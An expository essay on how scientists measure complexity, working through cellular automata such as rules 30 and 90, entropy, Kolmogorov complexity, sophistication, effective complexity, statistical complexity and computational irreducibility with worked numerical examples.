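# Measuring the complexity of a system for explanation and prediction

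## Prediction, explanation and the kinds of complexity

Scientists use the word "complexity" for several different quantities that express how hard a system is to describe, learn about, predict or understand. One "non-exhaustive list" had over forty such measures, according to *Measuring complexity* (2019), and researchers have defined many more since. The measures often disagree about the same system, as two simple cases show.

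The first example is a telephone directory that lists 100,000 subscribers alphabetically, each with a seven-digit number that the telephone company assigned without any pattern. The book is long, but looking up a name is simple. The user opens it in the middle, sees whether the name comes earlier or later, and keeps halving the remaining pages until they find it, after at most 17 comparisons.

An elementary cellular automaton is nearly the reverse. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps under one fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, so eight binary digits specify the rule. Some of these rules nevertheless produce patterns so irregular that Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who numbered the rules in 1983, used one to generate random integers in his software Mathematica.

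### Rule 30 by hand

Three cells that can each be 0 or 1 have eight possible arrangements. A rule assigns a new value to each arrangement, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. To number a rule, one lists the arrangements from 111 down to 000, writes the new value of the centre cell under each, and reads the eight new values as a binary number. The irregular rule that Wolfram used has this table:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
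|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 in ordinary notation, hence rule 30.

It starts from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 has the arrangement 001, the 1 itself has 010, and the cell to its right has 100. The table gives 1 for all three and 0 for 000, which is the arrangement everywhere else, so the row becomes 111 surrounded by 0s. In the second step, the arrangements other than 000 are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 11001. In the third, they are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which give 1101111.

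| Step | Cells around the centre |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

Anyone can continue the pattern on squared paper. The left side of the triangle develops regular stripes, but the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, passes many standard tests for randomness.

A table of the same size can also produce a very orderly pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* entry describes a front row of school students in which each wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of her two neighbours is wearing one now. Written as a table, this is rule 90. Starting from a single hat in the middle, it produces triangles nested inside triangles. The pattern is symmetric, so the middle student's neighbours always match and she never wears a hat again.

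Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by how their typical behaviour looks. In class 1, the row of cells soon becomes uniform (rules 0 and 32), and in class 2 it settles into stable or repeating stretches (rules 4 and 108). Class 3 patterns keep looking random (rule 30). In class 4, stable or repeating regions exist alongside structures that interact in complicated ways. The usual example is rule 110, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

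Sorting rules into classes is partly a matter of judgement. Rule 62 produces interacting structures and at first looks like class 4, but each collision destroys at least one of them, so the row ends in repetition and the rule counts as class 2. Rule 73's class depends on the starting row. From a random start it builds permanent walls, and the cells between them must eventually repeat. If every run of 0s or 1s in the starting row has odd length, the walls cannot form and the behaviour is class 3. The use of the word "complex" also varies. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) shows three cellular automata side by side. Most people would say the first is not complex, the middle one is usually called complex, and whether the third is complex depends on the definition. A rule's class also does not measure how hard the rule is to predict. Rule 90 looks random from a random start and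 falls in class 3, but mathematicians have an explicit formula for the value of any cell at any step.

### States, programs and entropy

A system is whatever someone has marked off for study, and its rule specifies how it gets from one moment to the next. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi uses "state" as physicists do, to mean something that contains all the information needed to determine the future, so that earlier states add nothing. In a cellular automaton, the state is the entire row rather than a single cell, because a cell's next value depends on its neighbours. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without further judgement. A program for the pattern above needs the starting row, the number of steps and instructions for applying the table, as well as Rule 30 itself.

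A bit is a binary digit, and also the unit for the information that settles one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Picking one rule out of 256 takes eight bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the mean number of bits is the Shannon entropy. For a quantity X that takes the value a with probability Pr(X = a), it is

$$H[X] = -\sum_{a} \Pr(X=a)\,\log_2 \Pr(X=a)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a good code can use few digits for the common outcome. A quantity with only one possible value has zero entropy.

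Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so it depends on what someone knows. A subscriber's seven-digit number has an entropy of about 23.3 bits (log₂ 10 bits per digit) before anyone opens the directory, and zero given the directory. The centre cell of rule 30 at step 1,000 also has zero entropy given the rule and the starting row, because only one value is possible. But entropy does not measure the work needed to find that value. Finding it by running the rule takes about 500,000 uses of the table, even for someone who skips every cell too far away to affect the centre in time.

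### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

Predicting an outcome means stating it, or its probability, before observing it. Explaining an outcome means saying what it depends on, so that we can also tell how it would have differed if something else had been different. People often expect prediction and explanation to go together, and in rule 90 they do, because the symmetry of the pattern lets us predict the value of the centre cell at every step and also explains that value.

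Shalizi gives an example from biology of prediction without causal explanation. One can predict which genetic variants an organism carries from its metabolic rates, but one cannot change its genes by changing its metabolism. Each can be used to predict the other, but only the genes affect the metabolism. A model that learned this relation from data could predict very well as long as new cases resembled the old ones, but anyone who used it to choose interventions would go wrong. An unmeasured third factor could also produce both of the quantities that vary together.

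Rule 30 is an example of explanation without prediction. If the centre and right cells are both 0, the new value copies the left cell; otherwise it is the opposite of the left cell. A change in the left cell alone therefore always changes the result. Suppose someone misreads one cell of the starting row. After one step the cell to its right is wrong, after two steps the next one is wrong, and after 1,000 steps the cell 1,000 places to the right is certain to be wrong. This completely explains why small errors never die out under rule 30, but it does not give the value of any cell at step 1,000.

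The same gap appears wherever people build models with many interacting parts. Every consequence of such a model follows logically from premises its builders wrote, but Shalizi observes that the builders generally cannot see those consequences without running a simulation.

The difficulty of a prediction also depends on what the forecaster has to deliver. A prediction may be a single value, a range or a whole probability distribution, and someone has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. For example, correctly predicting each cell in rule 30's centre column takes a great deal of effort, while giving even odds on every cell takes none.

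### Describing, learning and computing

The many measures become easier to survey with a division that Shalizi (2010), in *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, gave to a summer school on complex systems. He separated the complexity of describing a system in the preferred or optimal model, in bits; that of learning the model, in samples; and that of computing with it, in operations. He called the three "pretty much" orthogonal, which is to say that a high value of one implies little about the others. The hedge is fair, since a calculation that has to read all of a long description cannot be short. The directory and the automaton show how far apart they can lie all the same:

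| | Telephone directory | Rule 30 from a single 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing it | about 2.3 million bits for the numbers alone | 8 bits for the rule |
| Learning it | all 100,000 entries | the first five rows |
| Computing one answer | at most 17 comparisons | about 500,000 uses of the table for the centre cell at step 1,000, by plain running |

A learner has to see every subscriber's number, because none of them helps in guessing another. For rule 30, all eight arrangements have appeared by the fourth step, so five rows reveal the entire table, but only to an observer who already knows that the rule is one of the 256. If the next value might depend on five cells instead of three, there are 32 arrangements and more than four billion possible rules, and the same five rows are no longer enough to identify the rule. The automaton has not changed, but the learner now has to choose from a larger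 class of models.

Shalizi argues more generally that the complexity that matters for learning is that of the class of models, not that of the chosen model or the system. He imagines a machine that sorts a million data points into two categories without a mistake. If its true error rate were one in 100,000, the probability of this would be only about 0.000045. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence of a lower error rate if the machine was the first one tried, but weak evidence if it was found by searching through ten million machines. If all ten million had an error rate of one in 100,000, about 450 would be expected to make no mistakes by luck.

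Counting a system's parts is simpler, but it does not measure any of the three quantities. A row of a million cells that starts from a single 1 and follows rule 30 can be described with the same rule as a row of ten, and stating its size adds only about 20 bits. In learning, a model's parts are its parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. Statisticians measure the flexibility of a class of models by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of data points that members of the class can sort into two categories in every possible way. This can be much lower or much higher than the number of parameters. It is infinite for the class that sorts numbers x by whether sin(ax) is positive, even though a is the only parameter. Under rule 0, a million cells are all 0 after one step, so predicting their state requires no computation.

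Shalizi uses "complex" to mean roughly "many strongly interacting effective degrees of freedom", where a degree of freedom is an independent way in which the state can vary. This excludes systems with only a few variables, as well as systems with many variables that are mostly independent of one another or of which only a few make any difference.

### What a claim of complexity has to state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, objects to using "complexity" as an explanation. In *Say Not "Complexity"* he recalls asking a future colleague, Marcello, how an AI might work out the laws of a Rubik's cube for itself. Marcello began to say that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky answered that saying "complexity" "doesn't concentrate your probability mass", meaning that a real explanation must make some outcomes more likely and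 others less likely. If learning that a system is complex leaves all the probabilities unchanged, it has not reduced the entropy of the distribution over outcomes, and the speaker has used a word in place of a mechanism. The two later took to saying "magic" at such points, which made it clear that an explanation was still missing.

Yudkowsky grants that complexity has sound mathematical versions, among them the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and halts. But a formula alone does not meet the objection. Shalizi (1999), in *Complexity Measures*, a notebook page he was still updating in 2025, complains that researchers keep proposing new measures that are almost never related to any other variable and so form no part of any theory. In his overview of methods, he gives the example of an analyst who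 reports that healthy cells have a more complex pattern of gene expression than tumour cells. He argues that a biologist has no reason to care unless the number is also related to something else, such as how the cells respond to fluctuations or how easy they are to control.

A claim of complexity is therefore worth making when the person who makes it can state what becomes harder, for whom, and by how much. "The directory is complex" does not meet this standard. It would be better to state that a printer has to set 2.3 million bits' worth of digits, while a reader needs 17 comparisons. Similarly, someone who has only the table of rule 30, and runs it, must use it about 500,000 times to find the centre cell at step 1,000, whereas under rule 90 the answer is 0 without any calculation. A cleverer method might need fewer steps for rule 30. If no method can reduce the number substantially, the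 process is what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible.

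## How long the shortest description is

Eight bits identify rule 30 only for someone who already knows Wolfram's numbering. The 2.3 million bits for the telephone directory rest on a convention too, because they assume that the printer sets every number digit by digit. Kolmogorov complexity puts such descriptions on the same footing by requiring each of them to be a complete program for one fixed computer. For a string x of binary digits it is

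$$K(x)=\min_{r}\{\ell(r) : U(r)=x\}$$

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. The program r is a string of binary digits of length ℓ(r). It must print x exactly and then halt, but its running time does not affect the measure. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s.

Very short programs can print a million 0s or the first million cells in rule 30's centre column, although those cells look like coin flips. In an ordinary programming language, the rule 30 program needs 8 bits for the rule, about 20 for the number of cells, and at most a few thousand for the instructions that apply the rule. A million real coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the flips, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer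 than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of n − 10 bits or less, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 512 can have a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. For a saving of 100 bits, the proportion is below one in 2⁹⁹.

### The choice of language

A programmer who changes languages can keep all her old programs if she puts an interpreter in front of them, which is a program in the new language that carries out instructions written in the old one. If the interpreter has c bits, no string's complexity can rise by more than c through the change. The same holds in the other direction with another interpreter, so for any two languages

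$$|K_1(x)-K_2(x)|\le c \quad\text{for every } x$$

where c is the length of the longer interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two languages and is the same whether x has ten bits or ten billion.

An interpreter of 100,000 bits would change the figure for the directory by less than 5 per cent, but it is far larger than the eight bits of a rule number. One can also design a language in which the one-bit program 0 prints a chosen string and every other program is a program from the old language with a 1 in front. The chosen string then has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. So saying that one short string is more complex than another means little unless one specifies the language.

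Michael Timothy Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes this dependence much further. Bennett describes an environment as a set of states, and a fact as the set of states in which it holds. A vocabulary is a collection of facts that have their own words. The complexity of a behaviour is the number of words in the shortest statement that expresses it. In one of his examples, one fact holds in states 1, 2 and 4 and another in states 1, 3 and 4. Asserting both takes two words and narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 4. If the vocabulary also had a word for those two states, one word would be enough. If every possible fact had its own word, every statement would need only one word, so all behaviours would be equally complex. Bennett concludes that differences in complexity come from the limited vocabulary someone uses to describe the world. Wolfram's numbering works like a small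 complete vocabulary, since it gives rule 0 and rule 30 names of the same length.

Bennett argues that simple theories often predict well because they tend to express weak constraints, which leave many possibilities open and so help a learner generalise. In his earlier experiments, choosing weak constraints over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. Weakness and simplicity tend to occur together because engineers and natural selection both favour versatile vocabularies, in which weak constraints tend to have short expressions.

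*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* takes the opposite view, that complexity is "an objective attribute of the described object alone". Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of length. Bennett counts words, but an environment with n states has 2ⁿ possible facts, so choosing one word from the complete vocabulary takes n bits. With a million states, a one-word statement takes a million bits. All behaviours are still equally complex under such a code, but their descriptions are all long. The invariance theorem also covers only languages that a finite program can translate into one another. Two such languages may rank short strings differently, but they can disagree about whether a million coin flips are more complex than a million 0s only if the interpreter contains the flips, which would make it about a million bits long.

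Bennett is right about short descriptions, and that every ranking depends on a choice of language. But "illusion" is too strong a word for long data with a great deal of regularity, where any two ordinary programming languages agree closely about complexity. His claim about generalisation assumes that every task is equally likely, and a critic can reject that premise without taking any position on complexity.

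### What nobody can compute or prove

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Running all programs, shortest first, until one prints x doesn't work, because some programs never halt and no general method can tell which ones. To see why no other method works either, suppose a program of one million bits could compute K for any string. A few more lines would make it search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least two million bits. The complete program would be barely longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

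Compressing a file is an easy way to get an upper bound on the length of its shortest description, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original. If the compressor fails to shorten the file, a much shorter description may still exist. For example, an ordinary compressor would probably leave a million cells of rule 30's centre column about as long as before, although a program of a few thousand bits can print them all.

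Chaitin applied the same argument to proof. Suppose that only true statements follow from a fixed set of axioms. A program can list every proof from these axioms until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above n, and then print that string. The program's length is a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits for writing down n, which is less than n when n is large. The string would then have a complexity above n and also a description shorter than n, which is impossible. So every such set of axioms has a limit L, and no proof from those axioms can show that a particular string has a complexity above L. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while the largest AI models hold terabytes of information.

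A million flips of a fair coin will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program at least 100 bits shorter than it can generate, but no mathematician could ever prove this about the particular sequence that came up.

### Parts that are more complex than the whole

A short program can count from 0 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 in binary and print each number with 1,000 digits. Its output contains every possible string of 1,000 bits. Almost any single string on the list, however, has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, far more than the list. The extra bits are needed to say where on the list the string stands:

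$$K(\text{part})\le K(\text{whole})+K(\text{address})+c$$

Similarly, a book listing all ten million seven-digit numbers in order would be a hundred times as long as the directory, but a few lines of code would print it. The directory's 2.3 million bits record which of those numbers the company gave out and in what order they appear.

A short law for an entire system therefore does not guarantee a short description of any region inside it. Rule 30 and its starting row determine the whole pattern, but a description of one stretch of cells around step one trillion must either copy the stretch or give its row and position, which take about 40 bits each.

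### Two-part codes

An address records which case occurred, while the program for the whole records what all the cases share. A two-part code separates these two kinds of information deliberately. For a model m that assigns a probability m(x) to the data, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, write the total length as

$$L_m(x)=K(m)+\ell_m(x),\qquad \ell_m(x)=-\log_2 m(x)$$

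The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. An outcome to which the model assigns probability 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the model with the smallest total.

Suppose that 1,000 coin flips give 900 heads. Under a fair-coin model each flip costs 1 bit, which makes 1,000 bits. Under a model in which heads has probability 0.9, a head costs 0.152 bits and a tail 3.32, so the flips cost

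$$900\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+100\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 136.8+332.2=469.0\ \text{bits}$$

The bias has to be part of the description as well, but a rough value is good enough. Writing 0.89 in place of 0.90 would lengthen the second part by less than one bit. With 1,000 flips it is worth distinguishing about √1000 ≈ 32 values of the bias, and choosing one of 32 takes 5 bits. The total is about 474 bits, a saving of 526. (Both totals leave out the fixed cost of explaining what a coin model is.)

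With 530 heads, the best biased coin would shorten the description of the flips by only 2.6 bits but take 5 bits to state, so the shorter description treats the coin as fair. The two descriptions are equally long at about 542 heads. Counting the bits needed to state the model guards against mistaking noise for a pattern. For Shalizi's flawless sorting machine, the count must likewise include the 23 or so bits needed to identify it among the ten million candidates searched.

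The result still depends on which models are considered. If all 900 heads came first, the best coin model would still need 469 bits for the flips, because it treats each flip as independent of the others. A program that prints 900 heads and then 100 tails needs far fewer bits.

Elmoznino and colleagues compare the model to a programmer's library of reusable functions. If a block of code occurs once in each of two programs, turning it into a function doesn't shorten either program on its own, but it may shorten the two combined. The best model of a whole can therefore contain structure that is missing from the best models of its parts. Elmoznino and colleagues measure this additional structure by the number of extra bits needed to describe the model of the whole, given the models of the parts.

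### Sophistication

Kolmogorov complexity is flawed as a measure of organisation because it is highest for noise. A thousand fair coin flips come within a few bits of the maximum for any string of that length, while a thousand 0s come near the minimum. Entropy has the same flaw, since it is roughly the average Kolmogorov complexity of data from a computable distribution (*Algorithmic information theory*, 2008). The natural fix is to count only the structural information, which is the part of a description that states regularities.

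Kolmogorov proposed a version of this in a talk in Tallinn in 1974, according to the history in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). Moshe Koppel's version of 1988 goes by the name of sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) states it with sets. A model of x is any set S of strings that contains x, and a further log₂|S| bits pick x out of the set. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest model that gives a nearly optimal two-part description:

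$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x)=\min_{S\ni x}\{K(S) : K(S)+\log_2|S|\le K(x)+c\}$$

For 1,000 fair flips, a suitable model is the set of all strings of that length, which takes very few bits to describe. For a thousand 0s, the set that contains only that string is just as simple, so both strings have low sophistication. For the sequence with 900 heads, a suitable model is the set of all sequences of that length with exactly 900 heads. Specifying the number of heads takes about 10 bits and picking out the sequence from the set takes 464, so the total is again 474. If the order of the heads has no further pattern, the sophistication is about 10 bits plus a fixed overhead.

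*Meaningful Information* shows the same thing with a curve that gives the length of the shortest two-part code for each limit on the model's size in bits. For this sequence, the curve starts near 1,000, falls to about 474 once the limit is high enough for the model to include the number of heads, and stays there. Sophistication is the model size at which the curve stops falling.

Koppel used programs instead of sets. He split the description into a program and its input, and required the program to halt on every possible input. Without that requirement, the universal machine could be the program for every string, with the string's entire shortest description as its input, and no string would have any significant structure.

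The slack c is a problem because different values can select different models. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains why it is hard to do without. A two-part description implicitly contains the length of each part, whereas the shortest program contains only its own length, so the two can rarely match exactly in length. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow avoid a fixed c by minimising the sum of c and the sophistication. The physicist Peter Grassberger raises another difficulty in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012). When a process depends on an arbitrary real number, such as a coin's exact bias, longer data justify specifying that number to more digits. A million flips would warrant about 10 bits for the bias instead of 5, and the number of bits grows without limit, so even a biased coin has infinite sophistication in the long run.

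It is also impossible to prove that a given string is highly sophisticated. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a proof by Antunes and colleagues that such strings exist, but adds that nobody can identify one. The set containing only x counts as a model once c covers a small overhead, so sophistication cannot be much larger than K(x). Proving that a string is highly sophisticated would therefore prove that its Kolmogorov complexity is high, which Chaitin's limit rules out beyond a few thousand bits.

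The objection defeats any claim to have measured all the structure in an object. Comparisons between stated models remain valid, and anyone can check that the biased coin gives a description 526 bits shorter than the fair one. But such a comparison cannot show that no better model exists. For example, Rule 30's centre column looks random to someone who does not have the rule, yet its sophistication is at most the few thousand bits of its program.

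### Effective complexity

Two other physicists, Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, looked for a quantity that is low for both perfect order and complete disorder. Their measure, effective complexity, treats a string as a typical member of an ensemble, which is a set of possible strings with a probability for each. The string's effective complexity is the length of the shortest description of that ensemble. *Measuring complexity* notes that a string with many regularities on many different length scales has a high effective complexity, and that replacing some of its regular bits with random ones lowers it.

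The value depends on which regularities go into the ensemble, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd acknowledged. Three observers of the 1,000 flips could reasonably report three different numbers (all without fixed overheads):

| What the observer treats as regular | Effective complexity | Entropy of the ensemble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length only | about 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| The length and the number of heads | about 10 bits | 464 bits | 474 bits |
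| Every single flip | about 474 bits | 0 bits | 474 bits |

As *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) explains, Gell-Mann and Lloyd called the sum in the last column the total information and chose the ensemble that makes it smallest. If several ensembles tie, they chose the one with the lowest effective complexity. This eliminates the first observer, who missed the bias, and then the third, who mistook accidents for rules, leaving 10 bits.

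The answer works as long as everybody agrees on which ensembles to consider. If all computable ensembles are allowed, the smallest total is close to K(x), and nobody can compute it. If only some are allowed, the observer still has to choose which ones. That is still an improvement, because the observer can announce the choice in advance and others can repeat the calculation.

*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines effective complexity precisely and proves that incompressible strings are effectively simple, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd intended. It also proves that some strings have an effective complexity close to their length. But a string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large logical depth, which is the running time of its shortest, or nearly shortest, program. It is therefore doubtful that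 any physical process has produced an object with very high effective complexity in this formal sense.

### The memory an optimal forecast needs

Grassberger responded to the problem of noise more radically, by assigning complexity to the ensemble of strings rather than to individual strings. The ensemble of all random strings is easy to describe, even though a single random string is hard to describe. In *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that*, Grassberger (2017) also separates how far a forecast is possible from how difficult the best forecast is. For example, nobody can forecast a fair coin, but the best forecast is trivial because it is just a guess. His measure is the average amount of information about the past that a forecaster must store to make the best possible forecast.

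James Crutchfield and Karl Young named this quantity "statistical complexity" in 1989. Grassberger says he had already defined it under another name and explained it to Crutchfield at a workshop in 1987. Shalizi credits Grassberger with the idea but says he gave no procedure for finding the best predictive models. Grassberger rejects a related charge that his concepts lacked operational definitions, arguing that he could not have published exact values without such definitions.

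The construction begins with causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\Pr(\text{future}\mid\text{past}_1)=\Pr(\text{future}\mid\text{past}_2)$$

A forecaster who knows the current state needs no other information about the past. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the distribution over states, where each state's probability is the fraction of time the process spends in it.

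For example, suppose a source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 1, and always emits 1 after a 0. Only the last symbol affects the forecast, so all pasts that end in 1 give the same forecast and form one causal state, A. All pasts that end in 0 form the other, B.

To find how often each state occurs, note that the source enters B only when it is in A and emits a 0, which happens half the time. B is therefore half as frequent as A, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The memory is

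$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3\approx 0.918\ \text{bits}$$

The next symbol carries 1 bit of new randomness in state A and none in state B, which averages 0.667 bits per symbol. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) derives the same values. If a 1 followed a 1 two times in three, as in Grassberger's version of the example, the memory would fall to 0.811 bits and the randomness would rise to 0.689 bits per symbol.

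| Process | Causal states | Memory | New randomness per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| No two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.918 bits | 0.667 bits |

Predicting the coin requires no memory because every past gives the same forecast. Predicting the alternating sequence perfectly requires remembering the last symbol. More generally, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) show in *Taxonomy of Prediction* that a sequence that repeats after n symbols has n causal states and needs log₂ n bits of memory. A fixed pattern of 1,024 symbols, repeated forever, therefore scores 10 bits even though it is perfectly predictable. The measure excludes noise, but its high values are not limited to systems between order and disorder.

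The amount of memory also doesn't determine how far back a forecaster has to look. Mahoney and colleagues discuss a source whose 1s come only in unbroken runs of even length. At even odds, it has the same 0.918 bits of memory and 0.667 bits of randomness as the source without double 0s. But to know its state, the forecaster must know whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far, and the start of that run may be any distance back.

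Rule 30 also gives a surprising value, 0 bits of memory, when it starts from a row of fair coin flips. If we read the next row from right to left, each new cell is either a copy or the opposite of the old cell to its left, which has not affected any of the new cells already read. Each new cell is therefore also a fair coin flip, and reading the row requires no memory. The same is true of every later row. By this measure, a row produced by rule 30 is as simple as the blank row produced by rule 0. An observer who knows the rule and can also see the previous row can predict every cell with certainty.

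The causal states thus depend on what the observer records, which is a limited version of Bennett's point. Once the observer has chosen the variables, there is much less freedom. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that the causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all the information useful for prediction. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield present a proof that no equally accurate representation is smaller. Grassberger considers some of the proofs in this literature technically wrong because they do not account for what happens before a forecaster has seen enough symbols to know the state, but he expects them to be easy to fix.

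Estimating the states from data is less reliable. Suppose an analyst of the source without double 0s finds that a 1 follows 11 in 49.9 per cent of cases and follows 01 in exactly 50 per cent, and wrongly takes the difference to be real. State A then splits in two, leaving three states with probabilities of about 1/3 each, and the memory rises from 0.918 to 1.585 bits. Any difference, however tiny, would raise it by nearly as much. Grassberger points out that better data do not remove this danger, because the difference that the analyst has to judge shrinks along with the margin of error. He therefore avoided inferring such models at first, but later called this a mistake, since nobody can completely verify an empirical claim and an inferred model can serve as a conjecture for further testing.

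A forecaster can also merge nearly identical states and accept slightly imperfect forecasts. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* recommends this when exact forecasts would need infinite memory, but the result depends on which of the many possible definitions of acceptable error the analyst picks. All these figures apply to a forecaster who already knows the probabilities. Grassberger thought working out those probabilities might be the most fundamental task, but he left it aside because it was hard to discuss formally.

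## How much computation a prediction needs

The measures so far count the bits in a description or in a forecaster's memory, but not the computation needed to make a prediction. The amount of computation depends on whether the system's rule has a shortcut, a way to calculate the state after many steps without going through the steps in between.

### Rules with shortcuts

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Two steps reverse the value twice, so a cell ends up with the value that was two places to its left at the start. After 48 steps the whole row has moved 48 places to the right, and after 49 steps it has moved 49 places with its 0s and 1s swapped.

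Rule 90 adds a cell's two neighbours modulo 2, so the result is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If $s_t(x)$ is the value of the cell at position x after t steps, two further steps give

$$s_{t+2}(x)=s_t(x-2)+2s_t(x)+s_t(x+2)=s_t(x-2)+s_t(x+2)\pmod 2$$

The middle term is even, so it is zero modulo 2. Two steps therefore work like one step with neighbours twice as far away, and the same argument applies to four steps, eight steps and so on. After 1,024 steps, each cell is the sum modulo 2 of the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places away.

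Any other number of steps is a sum of different powers of two, and each power in the sum doubles the number of starting cells to add. For example, 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8 has six powers, so predicting 1,000 steps ahead means adding 64 cells. Predicting 1,023 steps ahead means adding 1,024 cells, which is still far less work than the million or so table lookups needed to run the system step by step.

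If rule 90 starts from a single 1, the forecaster can work out any cell without adding up other cells. The cell x places from the centre at step t is 1 exactly when t + x is even and the binary form of (t + x)/2 has 1s only where the binary form of t has them. The effort then grows with the number of binary digits in t, which is far smaller than t. Similarly, Wolfram reports in *A New Kind of Science* that for two simple automata, 20 steps of calculation give the outcome of a million steps, because a million has 20 binary digits.

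*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) compares the time needed to write out every row up to step n with the time needed to produce row n directly, starting from a single 1. If the pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, row n has 2n + 1 cells, so writing out all the rows takes about n² uses of the rule table. In the table below, "order n" means the time grows roughly in proportion to n.

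| Rules | Running every step | Producing row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | order n | constant time |
| 2, 16 | order n | order n |
| 90, 158 | order n² | order n |
| 30, 110 | order n² | unknown |

Rule 158 has an intricate table, but its output is easy to predict. It gives 1110011 at step 3 and 111011101 at step 4, and every later row continues one of these two patterns.

The method for rule 90 fails for rule 30 because the effects of separate cells do not add up. Under rule 30, both 010 and 001 give 1, so if the effects added up, 011 would give 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, but it gives 1. A forecaster can still take two steps at once with a larger table that lists the result for all 32 arrangements of the five cells that determine it. But a table for ten steps needs 2²¹ entries, about two million. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility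 and Unpredictability*, note that nobody knows a shortcut that gives every cell of the pattern without running the rule.

### Rule 110 as a computer

In 2004 Matthew Cook published the proof that rule 110 can carry out any computation, a property called universality. Zwirn and Delahaye describe rule 110 as the simplest rule known to be universal. In Cook's construction, the starting row encodes the program, structures that move across a repeating background represent the data, and their collisions perform the operations.

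Universality puts a provable limit on how much faster anyone can predict a machine's results than the machine produces them. The limit concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on one or more tapes. With more time, these machines can solve more problems. For example, two-tape machines can solve some problems in order n² log² n steps but not in order n² steps. A universal machine can imitate the machines that solve these problems, losing only a factor of about log n in speed. If someone could forecast the universal machine's results much faster than it produces them, the same method would solve those problems faster than is possible. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of order log² n.

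How far this argument extends to rule 110 depends on how many steps rule 110 takes to imitate one step of such a machine. The argument also applies only to methods that work for every starting row, so rule 110 could still have a shortcut when it starts from a single 1.

### What Wolfram claims

Wolfram had formulated the idea of computational irreducibility by 1984. According to him, predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Pioneer Works' *Picture This* compares an idealised planet with rule 30. A formula directly gives the planet's position after a million orbits, but to find the result of a million steps of rule 30, one can't expect to do much better than to run the rule.

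Wolfram bases the claim on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are "computations of equivalent sophistication". In the online edition of his book, at Wolfram Science, he separates two claims within the principle. The first is that there is an upper limit to how sophisticated a computation can be, and the second, much stronger, is that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches this limit.

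Wolfram infers computational irreducibility from his principle of computational equivalence. He thinks that predicting a system faster than it runs requires more sophisticated computations than the system performs. If the system's computations are already as sophisticated as possible, no such computations exist. He exempts repetitive and nested patterns, which always have shortcuts.

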